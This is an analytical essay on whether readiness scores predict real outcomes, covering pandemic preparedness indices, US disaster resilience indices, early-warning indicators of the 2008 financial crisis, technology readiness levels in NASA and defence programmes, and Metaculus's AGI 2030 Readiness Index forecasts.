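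The most informative countries are those that lacked a capacity and did well anyway. Bollyky and colleagues name Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic, which had low adjusted infection rates and fatality ratios despite low readiness scores. They conclude that a high score was both insufficient for success and "unnecessary".

Their examples count against the need for a high *total* score, provided the modelled figures for these countries are right. They are weaker evidence against the need for any particular capacity, because a country with a low total can still have the one capacity that matters, or acquire it in time. Bell and Nuzzo report that many countries set up laboratories and teams of contact tracers during the emergency. To test whether laboratories are necessary, researchers would have to record which countries had working ones as the virus spread, and look for countries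 that controlled it without them.

Most defenders of the indices probably mean only that capacities help where governments use them and the public cooperates. If that is true, countries with more laboratories should have fewer deaths mainly where government is effective or trust is high. Researchers could test this by checking whether the link between laboratories and fewer deaths gets stronger as trust rises. Neither Bollyky and colleagues nor Ledesma and colleagues did so, because both examined one indicator at a time. Stoto and colleagues write that Ledesma and colleagues controlled for the index's other components, and take the result as a sign that the index measures both preparedness and "social capital". But each regression in Ledesma and colleagues' study included only one component and income, so it can't show what laboratories or plans add after accounting for government effectiveness.

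There is some evidence that the capacities help with smaller threats. Satria and Tsai cite pre-pandemic research by Semenza and colleagues, in which a 10% higher SPAR score was associated with 14% to 20% fewer cross-border disease threats. Laboratories and surveillance may be better at stopping an outbreak early than at limiting deaths once a virus has spread widely. If so, total COVID-19 deaths were a poor test of these capacities, and a fairer test would use a measure closer to their purpose, such as how quickly a country detects an outbreak.

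### Accountability and unstable systems

Stoto and colleagues also argue that countries can't hold one another to account for good leadership or public trust, as they can for treaty obligations. This is a reasonable argument for leaving trust out of SPAR, which checks whether governments meet their duties under the International Health Regulations. It is a weaker argument for leaving trust out of an index that outsiders compile, and the GHS Index already scores public confidence in government. Bell and Nuzzo even write that countries should be held accountable if they fail to use their capacities or to address risks such as public distrust.

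A government can also be held accountable for what it does to earn trust, even if not for how much it is trusted. Bollyky and colleagues recount that during the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, organisers trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households daily and identify infected people. An assessor could check for such a programme as easily as for a laboratory.

Stoto and colleagues' last argument is that predictive validity suits systems in which causes have stable effects. For example, hospitals that follow infection-control rules can be expected to have lower surgical mortality. In a pandemic, the effect of any measure depends on leadership, timing and changing circumstances, so they recommend detailed case studies. They are right that a single death total leaves out much, including who died, when, and what other harm the response did.

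But if the effects are too unstable to predict, they can't support confident advice about what to build either. Case studies can explain why a laboratory helped in one country, but only further cases can show whether the explanation holds elsewhere.

### The makers' disclaimer

Bell and Nuzzo, who helped make the GHS Index, write that it can identify a country's capacities but "cannot predict whether or how well a country will use them". According to its website, the index "should not be used as a predictive model".

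The denial is fair for any single country, since nobody could have predicted from documents published in 2019 how a particular president would behave. But the makers have often relied on the scores being right on average. On 13 March 2020, GHS Index (2020) made what amounted to a forecast when it combined some of the index's indicators with flight data and named 73 countries as "more vulnerable to emerging outbreaks". The list included China and Italy, which already had severe epidemics. The United States scored far above the cut-off of 50.

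Bell and Nuzzo also write that having capacities in place before a crisis "unequivocally offers the best protection", which is a prediction about countries in general. The Nuclear Threat Initiative later publicised the study by Ledesma and colleagues as showing that the pandemic was less deadly in countries that rank high on the index. If that result is evidence for the index, contrary results must be evidence against it.

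The ranking's makers deserve credit for warning that no country was fully prepared. In that warning, Cameron and colleagues specifically mentioned fast-spreading respiratory diseases. Baum and colleagues criticize the ranking but agree that this part of the forecast was accurate. However, the warning applied to every country, so it can't justify ranking some above others.

A ranking of countries by hospital beds per person is only a description. It begins to imply a prediction when analysts add laws, laboratories and emergency plans and call the total "preparedness". The weights then express a judgement about which items matter more in an emergency, and the name gives readers reason to expect better results from the countries at the top. Readers did so from the start. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic* observed that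 South Korea had "mostly lived up to its ninth-place rank".

Publishing the separate items without a total would reduce the problem but might not end it. The WHO did not design the JEE to compare countries, but an outside initiative, Prevent Epidemics, combined its components into an overall score, which Bollyky and colleagues then tested against infections and deaths.

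## Tests on natural disasters and financial crises

Natural disasters offer more chances to test a readiness score than COVID-19 does, because storms and floods hit the same places repeatedly. COVID-19 produced only one death toll per country, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret it. Financial crises fall in between, because countries have had many of them, but the 2008 crisis hit nearly all the rich economies at once and was in effect a single large shock.

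### Five disaster indices in the southeastern United States

Several American research groups score counties or cities on how well they would cope with a disaster. Places that score high on a resilience index should suffer less harm, and places that score high on a vulnerability index should suffer more. Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, tested three resilience indices and two vulnerability indices on data from ten states in the southeastern United States from 2000 to 2012. The data cover more than 67,000 "county-events", each one storm, flood or other event in one county, which together caused over $170 billion of damage and 3,394 deaths.

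For each index, Bakkensen and colleagues tested whether counties with better scores had less damage from events of the same strength. They controlled for the value of property in the county and how often disasters struck it, so the test accounts for hazard and exposure better than most of the pandemic studies did. They ran similar regressions for deaths and for the number of federal disaster declarations, but didn't adjust these for the strength of the events.

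| Index | Type | Indicators | Property damage | Deaths | Disaster declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Resilience Index for Communities (BRIC) | Resilience | 36 | Opposite | Unclear | Opposite |
| Community Disaster Resilience Index (CDRI) | Resilience | 75 | As expected | As expected | Unclear |
| Resilience Capacity Index (RCI) | Resilience | 12 | As expected | As expected | Unclear |
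| Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) | Vulnerability | 42, reduced to 11 factors | As expected | Unclear | As expected |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) | Vulnerability | 15 | As expected | As expected | Opposite |

Eight of the 15 associations had the expected direction, three had the opposite direction, and four were not statistically significant. The SVI's results for deaths and declarations are the weakest of the significant ones, reaching only the 10% level instead of the usual 5%. According to the study's abstract, two indices explain declarations, but the results show only one, SoVI. Declarations are the least reliable of the three outcomes, as Bakkensen and colleagues acknowledge, because politics influences them.

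BRIC is one of the most cited resilience indices, and its makers chose its indicators carefully, but counties with higher BRIC scores had more damage. Counties with higher CDRI scores had less damage and fewer deaths, as expected. The two indices correlate at 0.81, so even closely correlated indices can give opposite predictions. Coverage may explain part of the difference, because the CDRI covers 143 counties on or near the Gulf Coast, while BRIC covers 736 counties and leaves out Texas and Louisiana.

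Even the indices that passed were weak predictors. Bakkensen and colleagues estimated that a county ranked by SoVI as more vulnerable than about five in six others would have about 17% more damage than an average county from an event of the same strength. An emergency planner might find that useful, but the whole regression, including the adjustments, accounted for less than 9% of the variation in damage, so the score is a poor guide to how much damage the next storm will do.

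The number of events also makes the test look stronger than it is. Each county has one score for the whole period, and one storm system can damage dozens of counties, so the 67,000 county-events amount to far fewer than 67,000 independent tests. The damage regressions use only events with a recorded strength, such as hail, thunderstorms and tornadoes, which probably leaves out hurricanes. A county's record in ordinary storms may be a poor guide to how it would cope with a catastrophe. The RCI's success can't count as prediction, because the index uses data from 2009 and 2010, after most of the events.

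### Recovery and borrowed scores

A resilient place should recover quickly as well as limit damage and deaths. Gu, Dillard and Gerst (2025), in *Assessment of community resilience frameworks*, therefore tested several widely used resilience indices against what happened to counties after disasters. They compared population, employment and life expectancy before and after disasters in 1,716 American counties that had at least one presidential disaster declaration over two decades. From these figures they estimated how well each county had limited the initial harm and how well it had recovered.

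More complex indices did not necessarily do better. Many group indicators into areas and combine the area scores into a total, as the AIPI does. Gu and colleagues found that this design produced relations with the outcomes that were unintended and hard to interpret.

Comparing a county with its own past is an improvement because it controls for many lasting differences between rich and poor places. But a county's figures can recover even if the residents who lived through the disaster haven't. If a flood drives out poor residents and richer people replace them, the population returns to normal and life expectancy may even rise, though nobody's health has improved.

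People also use scores to predict outcomes they weren't designed to predict. Gun violence researchers, for example, have begun to use the SVI to identify neighbourhoods at risk. *Misappropriating vulnerability* (Vogel, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the SVI with an ordinary index of concentrated disadvantage in 84 American cities, and the SVI consistently did worse.

### The search for causes of the 2008 crisis

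In April 2009, the leaders of the G20 asked the IMF and the Financial Stability Board to provide early warning of financial risks. An early warning system would have to predict both when a crisis will come and which countries it will hit. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) tried only the second task, which they considered easier. They looked for figures from 2006 or earlier that could explain which of 107 countries suffered most.

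They treated the severity of a country's crisis as something that nobody can observe directly, and estimated it from four symptoms in 2008: economic growth and changes in the stock market, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating. Iceland was hit hardest, with a 90% fall in its stock market. Their model has two parts:

symptom = *β* × severity + error

severity = *γ* × cause + error

Here *β* measures how strongly a symptom reflects severity, and *γ* is the association between a possible cause and severity. Rose and Spiegel estimated both parts together. They always included population and income per head, and added more than 60 other possible causes one at a time.

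Only one of these, stock market growth relative to GDP between 2003 and 2006, predicted severity in every version of the analysis. Countries with more growth had worse crises. This is partly unsurprising, because a fall in the stock market was one of the four symptoms, and the markets that had risen most had the furthest to fall. Rising house prices, which many economists blamed for the crisis, were not clearly associated with severity.

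The part on regulation and institutions came closest to testing readiness. Rose and Spiegel tried ten measures of financial policy, including how strictly countries regulated banks' capital and whether supervisors could act promptly against a weak bank. They also tried 13 measures of institutions, such as the rule of law and control of corruption. None of the 23 was significantly associated with severity in the main analysis, though many estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real benefit. The stock market boom is a sign of exposure to a crash. So is a current account deficit, which means that a country depends on money from abroad. These deficits went with worse crises in four of the five versions of the analysis.

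The relation between income per head and harm depends on the hazard. Richer European countries had fewer excess deaths from COVID-19, but richer countries in Rose and Spiegel's sample had worse financial crises.

### False positives among 60 indicators

Anyone who tests 60 indicators should expect a few to look useful even if none of them is. At the 5% level, an indicator that has nothing to do with the outcome still has a one in 20 chance of appearing significant. Among 60 unrelated indicators, the expected number of false positives is

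60 × 0.05 = 3

and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A researcher could report the three successes, find a sensible economic reason for each, and present the result as an early-warning system.

In Rose and Spiegel's main analysis, seven of the 63 added indicators were significant, compared with about three expected by chance. If the indicators were independent, seven or more would be significant by chance about 4% of the time. But several of them measure nearly the same thing and so tend to be significant together, which makes seven chance results more likely. Chance is a poor explanation for the stock market result, because the coefficient is five times its standard error, but it is a better explanation for some of the others. For example, the ratio of short-term debt to reserves was significant in the main analysis but changed sign when Rose and Spiegel left the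 exchange rate out of the symptoms.

Repeating an analysis on the same countries in this way can expose fragile results, but an accidental pattern in the data may still appear. Testing on new events is a much better check. If researchers tested the 60 worthless indicators on a second, independent crisis, each would again have a 5% chance of passing. The expected number that pass both times is 60 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.15.

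Disasters recur often enough for researchers to routinely develop an index on some events and test it on others. For example, they could choose the weights for a county index using the storms of 2000 to 2006 and test them on the storms of 2007 to 2012. Bakkensen and colleagues didn't split their data, but they had less need to because the five indices weight their indicators or categories equally instead of using weights fitted to past damage.

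Researchers may have only one shock to study in the case of advanced AI, but they can still develop a score on half the countries and test it on the other half. This would expose most patterns that arose by chance, but not a predictor that worked only because of something peculiar to that shock, since both halves went through the same one.

### Foreign reserves and the dates of the crisis

Earlier financial crises can serve as the first set of events and 2008 as the second. Frankel and Saravelos (2012), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, reviewed 83 studies, nearly all of earlier crises, and counted how often each type of indicator had been significant. Central bank foreign reserves were significant in the most studies (50), followed by the real exchange rate (48). A country with large reserves can keep paying for imports and foreign debts when lenders pull out. A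 sharp rise in the real exchange rate makes a country's goods expensive abroad and may leave its currency overvalued.

Frankel and Saravelos then tested these and other indicators, all from 2007 or earlier, on the 2008–09 crisis. They used five measures of reserves and five measures of the crisis's effects, and 13 of the 25 combinations were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results, though the 25 tests overlap considerably. Reserves predicted the effects about as well after adjustment for income. A rising real exchange rate significantly predicted only trouble in the currency market.

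Rose and Spiegel had also tested reserves, with little success. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Rose and Spiegel (2009) | Frankel and Saravelos |
|---|---|---|
| Source of indicators | Explanations of the 2008 crisis | Studies of earlier crises |
| Period | Mainly calendar year 2008 | September 2008 to March 2009 for markets, mid-2008 to mid-2009 for output |
| Outcome | One estimate of severity from four symptoms | Currency, stock market, GDP, industrial production and borrowing from the IMF, each tested separately |
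| Main result | Only the stock market boom was a robust predictor | Reserves predicted several outcomes |

The period matters because the American bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008 and world stock markets fell until the following March. Figures for calendar year 2008 include more than eight months before the worst of the crisis and leave out its last months. Frankel and Saravelos think this probably explains why their results are stronger. Rose and Spiegel (2011) extended their analysis to 2009 in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* and still found few reliable indicators, but they again used annual data.

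Frankel and Saravelos's dates are sensible, but they chose them after seeing how the crisis had unfolded. When they changed some of the dates and measures, reserves remained a useful predictor, which is reassuring.

The choice of outcome matters too, because a country could escape one kind of harm and suffer another. Falls in currencies and industrial production correlated at only 0.11. The Baltic states kept their currencies fixed to the euro and had deep recessions. Japan's industrial output collapsed while the yen rose, so Rose and Spiegel's combined measure classed Japan as relatively unaffected. Frankel and Saravelos also included IMF borrowing as an outcome, which favours reserves as a predictor because countries borrow from the IMF largely when they are running out of foreign currency. But reserves also predicted falls in stock markets and industrial production, which aren't tied to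 reserves in this way.

A statistically significant predictor can still give poor warnings. Frankel and Saravelos used reserves and income to estimate each country's probability of borrowing from the IMF, and tested an alarm triggered by a probability of one third. It would have flagged about three in ten of the countries that borrowed and two in ten of those that didn't. At those rates, if 20 out of 100 countries were going to borrow, the alarm would correctly flag six, miss 14 and wrongly flag 16 others.

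In studies of earlier crises, fast economic growth had usually been a sign of safety. Frankel and Saravelos found that in 2008–09, after adjusting for income, the countries that had been growing fastest had larger falls in GDP. They concluded that growth should no longer count as a warning indicator, because its relation to crises had reversed. A score fitted to the earlier crises would have rated these countries as safer because of their growth.

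## How technology readiness levels were tested

Engineers can test a readiness score more easily than people who prepare for epidemics or financial crises can. A spacecraft project starts with a planned completion date and a budget, so anyone can check later how far it missed them. Space agencies and armies also regularly start new projects, and one project's problems are mostly independent of another's.

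A technology readiness level (TRL) is a number from 1 to 9 for how far a technology has been shown to work. A NASA researcher devised the first version, with seven levels, in 1974, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) recounts that NASA's researchers and mission planners had disagreed about what counted as proof that a technology was ready. NASA published a nine-level version in 1995, and in 2001 the US Department of Defense began requiring TRLs in all its new procurement programmes.

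### Nine levels of demonstration

A technology's readiness level depends on which demonstrations it has passed. At each higher level, the version tested is closer to the finished product, or the test conditions are closer to real use. GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) illustrates most of the levels with an aircraft radio.

| Level | What someone has shown | The radio |
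|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles | – |
| 2 | A concept or an application | An engineer has the idea for a new radio |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the critical function | Studies and tests of single elements, such as a circuit, support the idea |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | – |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Hand-built versions of all the basic parts, wired together on plywood, work as a radio |
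| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A generic model works in a laboratory |
| 7 | A prototype works in its operating environment | A radio close to the final design works aboard a substitute aircraft |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The final radio works in the intended cockpit, alongside the other equipment |
| 9 | The system succeeds in real missions | The radio works through several test missions |

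A "relevant environment" stresses a technology in the same ways real use would. A technology studied only on paper can reach no higher than level 2, however good the study is.

The US Navy's Virginia-class submarine shows how demanding the scale can be. Its periscope uses sensors and cables instead of a long tube through the decks, so the designers had to arrange much of the submarine around it. Developers tested the periscope on land in 1991, which put it at level 5. The Navy then took it to sea on another submarine in 1992 and 1993, and programme officials rated it at level 9. The Navy did not make it a requirement for the new class until 1995.

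### GAO's 23 technologies

GAO's 1999 report was an influential early test of whether the levels predict delays and cost overruns. It covered 23 technologies, four from the companies Ford and Hughes and 19 from five weapon programmes. GAO asked each technology's managers what level the technology had reached when it entered a product's design, and the answers ranged from 2 to 9. Products whose technologies had started at high levels were better able to meet their targets for cost, schedule and performance.

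GAO published results for the products that had been in development long enough:

| Product | Levels of its new technologies at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8, 8 | None | None |

The table lists 13 technologies but only four products, and cost and delay apply to whole products. Even if readiness levels were unrelated to delays, the two least mature products would be the two late ones by chance one time in six.

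GAO's choice of cases makes the contrast even less informative. Both late products were Army weapons, while both on-time products came from private companies that GAO had picked because they were known for developing advanced products quickly. The Army also launches a programme several years earlier in development than a company does, so the readiness levels come from different stages. The managers rated their own technologies in retrospect, and someone who knows that a sensor caused years of trouble may well remember it as less mature than it seemed at the time.

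A comparison within the Comanche programme avoids some of these problems. The engine and rotor started at level 5 and added little to the delays. The avionics and an infrared sensor started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had passed level 5. All four technologies had the same customer, so differences between armies and companies can't explain the result. But GAO warns that the Comanche was late for many reasons, including changes to its funding and scope.

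A high readiness level may also be a sign of good management. In GAO's successful cases, research teams usually kept a technology until it was mature, and product managers could turn it down. Ford's Jaguar team rejected a night-vision system that had reached level 8 because it cost too much. Managers with that much freedom would probably have had fewer delays under any scoring system.

GAO reprinted the table in its 2020 guide to support its statement that TRLs "have proven to be reliable indicators" of maturity and later success. Elsewhere, the guide says that a readiness assessment does not measure a project's risk or its ability to meet cost and schedule goals. The GHS Index team similarly denied that its scores were predictions but cited favourable results.

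### Delays in 28 NASA programmes

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, tried to predict the size of delays. They had data on 28 NASA programmes and calculated each one's relative schedule slippage:

slippage = (final duration − first estimate) / first estimate × 100%

A programme that planned to take five years and took eight would have a slippage of 60%.

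Each programme contains many components at different levels, so Dubos and colleagues used an average weighted by cost and rounded it down. Average slippage fell steadily as the starting level rose:

| Level at the start | Average slippage | Slippage predicted by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% |

The curve is 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL), so each extra level cuts the predicted slippage by about 43%. It accounts for 94% of the variation in average slippage (R² = 0.94).

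That figure, remarkable for any readiness score, describes five averages rather than 28 individual programmes. Averaging removes most of the differences between programmes at the same level. Suppose there are six projects, two each at levels 4, 6 and 8. One project in each pair finishes on time, and the others finish 150%, 80% and 10% late, respectively. The average delays are 75%, 40% and 5%, which lie exactly on a straight line, so R² is 1. Across the six individual projects, the same line accounts for only 25% of the variation, which is the figure a manager responsible for one project needs to know.

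The real data have the same pattern. At every level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on schedule, while the worst delays at level 4 were around 200%. In *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011), the risk analyst Edmund Conrow challenged the analysis. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) reports that his regression on the source data had an R² of 0.26. It also reports that when Conrow repeated the original calculations and adjusted for the small number of data points, he got R² values of 0.52 and 0.02. Dubos and colleagues had urged caution about the 94% because they had only about six programmes per level.

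The result could still help with planning. Dubos and colleagues had too few programmes to establish how slippage at each level is really distributed, so for illustration they assumed a normal distribution and calculated how much spare time a programme should allow. Under that assumption, a programme starting at level 6 that adds 30% to its schedule would still have about an even chance of running late. Adding 43% would reduce the chance to one in five.

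The outcome can also be manipulated, because slippage depends on the first estimate. A programme scheduled for ten years that takes ten has no slippage, while one scheduled for five that takes eight has 60% slippage despite finishing sooner. Dubos and colleagues suspect that the first estimates for the punctual programmes at levels 4 and 5 included extra time.

### Larger samples of weapon programmes

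Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 American defence programmes. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. In the others, development costs grew by 32% on average and the schedule slipped by 20 months. This is much better evidence than GAO had from its four products, and all the programmes had the same customer.

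They also cite a study of 37 weapon systems, which found that guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns. The study is apparently *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* by Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015), which examined cost and schedule changes during engineering and manufacturing development, the phase before full production. It considered both TRLs and design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release. Conrow, a leading critic of treating TRLs as precise measurements, was a co-author.

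A programme's ambition could explain some of the link between low TRLs and delays. The Department of Defense sometimes chooses immature technology because it wants a weapon that can meet future threats. Such a weapon may also be larger and more complicated, which would make it harder to finish on time even if every part were mature. To show that TRLs have incremental validity, researchers would need to compare programmes of similar size and complexity that started at different levels.

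*System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution* (Kamp and Malalla, 2019) included more of these other factors. It used 151 yearly observations of 48 weapon programmes, taken from public reports issued between 2007 and 2017. Programmes rarely publish their levels, so Kamp and Malalla estimated them from the tests each programme had completed. Programmes with larger schedule changes tended to have lower estimated levels. But a delayed programme completes its tests late, which lowers its estimated level whatever caused the delay. The study therefore can't show that a low level at the start predicts a delay later.

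Kamp and Malalla also left out cancelled programmes, which include some of the worst outcomes. The Army's Future Combat Systems, a group of 14 weapon systems and an information network, had spent $12 billion and used half its planned development time by 2008, when GAO reported that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The Army cancelled it in 2011, so a study of delays among surviving programmes would miss it. GAO blames the cancellation partly on the technology but also on cost, weak oversight and the Army's buying strategy.

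Assessing a technology may do little good by itself. Kamp and Malalla cite research by Bailey and colleagues, who found that the engineering work behind a readiness assessment predicted a programme's performance but the assessment itself did not. Olechowski and colleagues cite another study that found no significant correlation between holding a formal assessment and performance. Countries that completed outside reviews of their health services did no better against COVID-19 either. In both fields, the benefit probably depends on whether anyone fixes the problems an assessment reveals.

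The evidence as a whole suggests that projects that start with immature technology have longer delays on average, but it doesn't support precise forecasts for single projects. *Parametric Modeling for Early Tech Development* (Alexander, 2017) notes that existing cost and schedule models give varying results, and that most rely on limited data or cover only a few kinds of technology.

### What the models assume

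El-Khoury and Kenley explain some of the disagreement between models by sorting their assumptions from weakest to strongest. The weakest is that technologies pass through the levels in order. The next is that each step takes a characteristic amount of time, and the third is that a technology's speed on early steps helps predict its speed on later ones. The strongest is that the level number itself measures maturity and risk.

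They tested the first three with two datasets. One covers 19 aeronautical technologies at NASA, with dates that staff recalled in interviews. It includes only technologies that reached level 6 or 9, so it can't show how often technologies fail before then. The other covers 582 Army technologies but gives planned dates rather than actual ones.

The first assumption follows almost directly from the definition of the scale, because a technology at level 7 has fewer steps left than one at level 3, so less can go wrong. In the NASA data, the standard deviation of the remaining development time, a measure of how widely the times vary, was more than ten years up to level 5 but 5.6 years from level 6. El-Khoury and Kenley take this drop as support for GAO's advice to wait until level 7.

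However, most of the drop in uncertainty comes from one technology, the tiltrotor, which lets an aircraft take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. It took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6, while none of the other 18 technologies took more than six. Uncertainty would still fall without the tiltrotor, but far less abruptly, so these data are weak evidence for any particular threshold.

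The third assumption held only for the early steps. Technologies that moved quickly from level 2 to level 3 also tended to move quickly from level 3 to level 4, with a correlation of 0.91. But early speed was almost unrelated to how long a technology took to move from level 6 to level 7. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest this is because a research laboratory often hands the technology over at about level 6 to a team that builds a working system.

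### Unequal steps

The strongest assumption is the hardest to defend because TRLs are ordinal. They rank technologies but don't measure the distance between them, so the letters A to I would work just as well, and an average of levels has no clear meaning. If half of a satellite's budget goes on parts at level 3 and half on parts at level 9, its average is 6, the same as for a satellite built entirely from working prototypes.

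Conrow tried to solve this by asking experts to compare the maturity of every pair of levels. He then fitted a formula to their answers:

adjusted level = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

On this scale, the step from 8 to 9 is almost six times as large as the step from 3 to 4. The satellite's two halves would score 0.67 and 9.09, for an average of 4.88, or about 7.2 on the original scale. That is more than a level above its original average, although nobody has done any further work on the satellite. A manager could not tell from either average that half the budget is going on parts at a very early stage of development.

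El-Khoury and Kenley object that the experts had to judge "maturity", which can mean several things. They suggest treating each level as a separate category, so that a regression estimates the typical delay at each level without assuming how far apart the levels are. This is sound, but it needs more projects at each level than most studies have. The size of each step between levels can also vary between technologies, as Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, so a single conversion may not suit all of them.

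A TRL also describes only what a technology has achieved so far. A technology at level 6 may still need years of expensive work, while another at level 2 may be easy to finish. Engineers have developed separate scales for the difficulty of the remaining work, and critics such as Conrow advise against using TRLs alone to assess risk.

### Problems in practice

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 people at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and identified 15 problems with TRLs. Several of the most serious arise when people use a scale designed for single components to judge a whole system.

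The scale doesn't directly cover how components work together. Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail when engineers connect them. An oil industry consultant told Olechowski and colleagues that pieces of equipment often don't match, or need several attempts before they work together. A BP manager with 18 years in the industry said many of the big mistakes there came from managing these connections badly.

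Some organisations avoid averaging by giving a system the level of its least mature part. This draws attention to the weakest part but can exaggerate its importance. A BP engineer described a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, whose rating would fall to level 3 because of new valves that nobody had tested under the sea. A quick test in a pressure chamber could have raised the valves to level 5. John Deere, which makes farm machinery, tried a formula that combines the readiness of the parts with that of their connections, but abandoned it because the mathematics didn't work.

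Assessors can also be too optimistic. The people who know a technology best are often those developing it, and they may want to protect its funding or their own past work. A John Deere manager said that whoever favours a technology will inevitably rate it higher than everyone else. The definitions allow this because terms such as "demonstration" and "relevant environment" are imprecise. At the train and aircraft maker Bombardier, one reviewer might ask for a physical test where another would accept a simulation. GAO's radio reaches level 6 in a laboratory, which a strict reader of NASA's definition might not accept as a relevant environment.

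Nineteen interviews had identified 15 problems but could not show which mattered most. For *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) asked 113 users to compare the problems. Each user saw 15 sets of five and picked the most and least critical problem in each. Integration ranked first, with 237 picks as most critical and only 30 as least critical. The connections between components ranked second, followed by changes to a system or its surroundings and the lack of a measure for the whole system.

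Subjective ratings came only ninth, with 123 votes for most critical and 106 for least. This slightly eases the worry that ratings are too optimistic, but nearly all the respondents were managers or engineers, who may not notice their own bias.

### From a technology to a society

TRL studies had fewer cases than the pandemic studies, but their cases didn't all go through the same shock. Researchers can also test a finding about TRLs on the next group of programmes a few years later.

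Engineering projects also have a clearer outcome. A country has no planned date for being ready for an epidemic, and the work of preparing never ends. Researchers could set a target for a narrower task, such as processing 10,000 test samples within three days of a request, and measure how far each country missed it. The result would be as measurable as a project's delay, but it would cover only a small part of what "ready" means.

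The standard of evidence is easier to transfer. Readiness scores for countries often give full marks for documents. The GHS Index, for example, gave the United States full marks for emergency planning despite a zero for exercises. On a scale like NASA's, an unrehearsed plan would stay near level 2. A country's testing network might reach level 4 when one laboratory correctly identifies known samples, and level 6 when many laboratories handle a simulated surge with their usual staff, suppliers and rules. It would reach level 9 only after coping with a real outbreak. For AI, the demonstrations could be exercises and real incidents.

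Testing the whole network would also address the problem that TRL users consider most critical, which is that parts assessed separately may not work together. An assessor who examined American laboratories separately from the rules that slowed their early COVID-19 testing might have approved both. A realistic exercise could have exposed the conflict, but only if it included the officials who enforce the rules.

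But a demonstration can go out of date. Under NASA's guidance, a unit is at level 9 only if it has worked in an identical configuration and environment. The same unit can drop to level 5 if engineers use it in a different configuration. By that standard, a country's success against one virus wouldn't prove it was ready for a virus that spreads differently, and a defence that worked against one generation of AI systems would need a new test against the next.

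Some organisations have adapted the TRL format to social questions. Innovation Fund Denmark, a public body that funds research, has a nine-step scale of societal readiness levels. It begins with identifying a problem, moves through steps that involve testing a solution with the people it affects, and ends with a solution that has been shown to work in practice. The scale rates a particular project, such as a new way of caring for patients at home, rather than a whole society's readiness for a technology.

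Studies of TRLs can't validate a societal readiness scale, because they compared technical maturity with costs and delays. A test of societal readiness levels would need a different outcome, such as the share of hospitals still using a new method five years later. Researchers would have to record the levels of many projects at the start, including projects that later failed, and check whether those levels predicted use better than the projects' budgets or TRLs did. They would also have to exclude projects already at the top of the scale, because a solution proven in practice is in use by definition.

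## Readiness scores made from forecasts

A readiness score can be a forecast, whereas a technology readiness level describes what engineers have already shown and national AI indices mostly use statistics from past years. In January 2025, Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, launched an index of how ready the world will be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in 2030. AGI usually means an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a skilled person.

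Metaculus's AGI 2030 Readiness Index gives a single number for the whole world, from −100 to 100. Metaculus has a separate AI Diffusion Index for how quickly society will integrate AI, so it distinguishes readiness from adoption more clearly than most national indices do.

### Eight questions for an oracle

The questions came from a workshop in November 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference. Hickman (2025) writes in *Announcing Indexes* that participants imagined AGI would arrive in 2030 and that they could ask an oracle three questions about the world just before it did. They criticised and defended one another's proposals, and each distributed ten points among the questions. This process identified eight questions as the most informative.

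The oracle is useful because it discourages people from choosing questions they can already answer, or two questions about nearly the same thing, since the second would waste a turn. Participants still disagreed about how likely the events were, how closely they were linked, and what readiness meant.

Two questions tied for the most points. One was about laws requiring AI companies to be transparent, accept outside audits and follow their responsible scaling policies, which are the companies' own written commitments to add safeguards as their models become more capable. The other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

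The next table shows forecasts for four more questions. "Frontier" labs and models are the most advanced ones, and "alignment" is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

| Question | Earlier forecast | Forecast in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will every frontier lab collaborate with at least one other on alignment or safety research on 1 January 2030? | 7% (November 2025) | 11% |
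| Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without an outside evaluation of its dangerous capabilities? | 60% (October 2025) | 75% |
| What share of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the time sufficient? | 40.6% (September 2025) | 19.8% |
| Will there be a global mechanism for distributing AI's benefits before 1 January 2030? | 0.5% (October 2025) | – |

Metaculus was still finalising the last question when it published the page for its *AGI Readiness Index*. The question about experts probably belongs to the index too, since it has the same opening and closing dates as the one about evaluations. None of the first three questions can resolve (get a final answer) before 2029.

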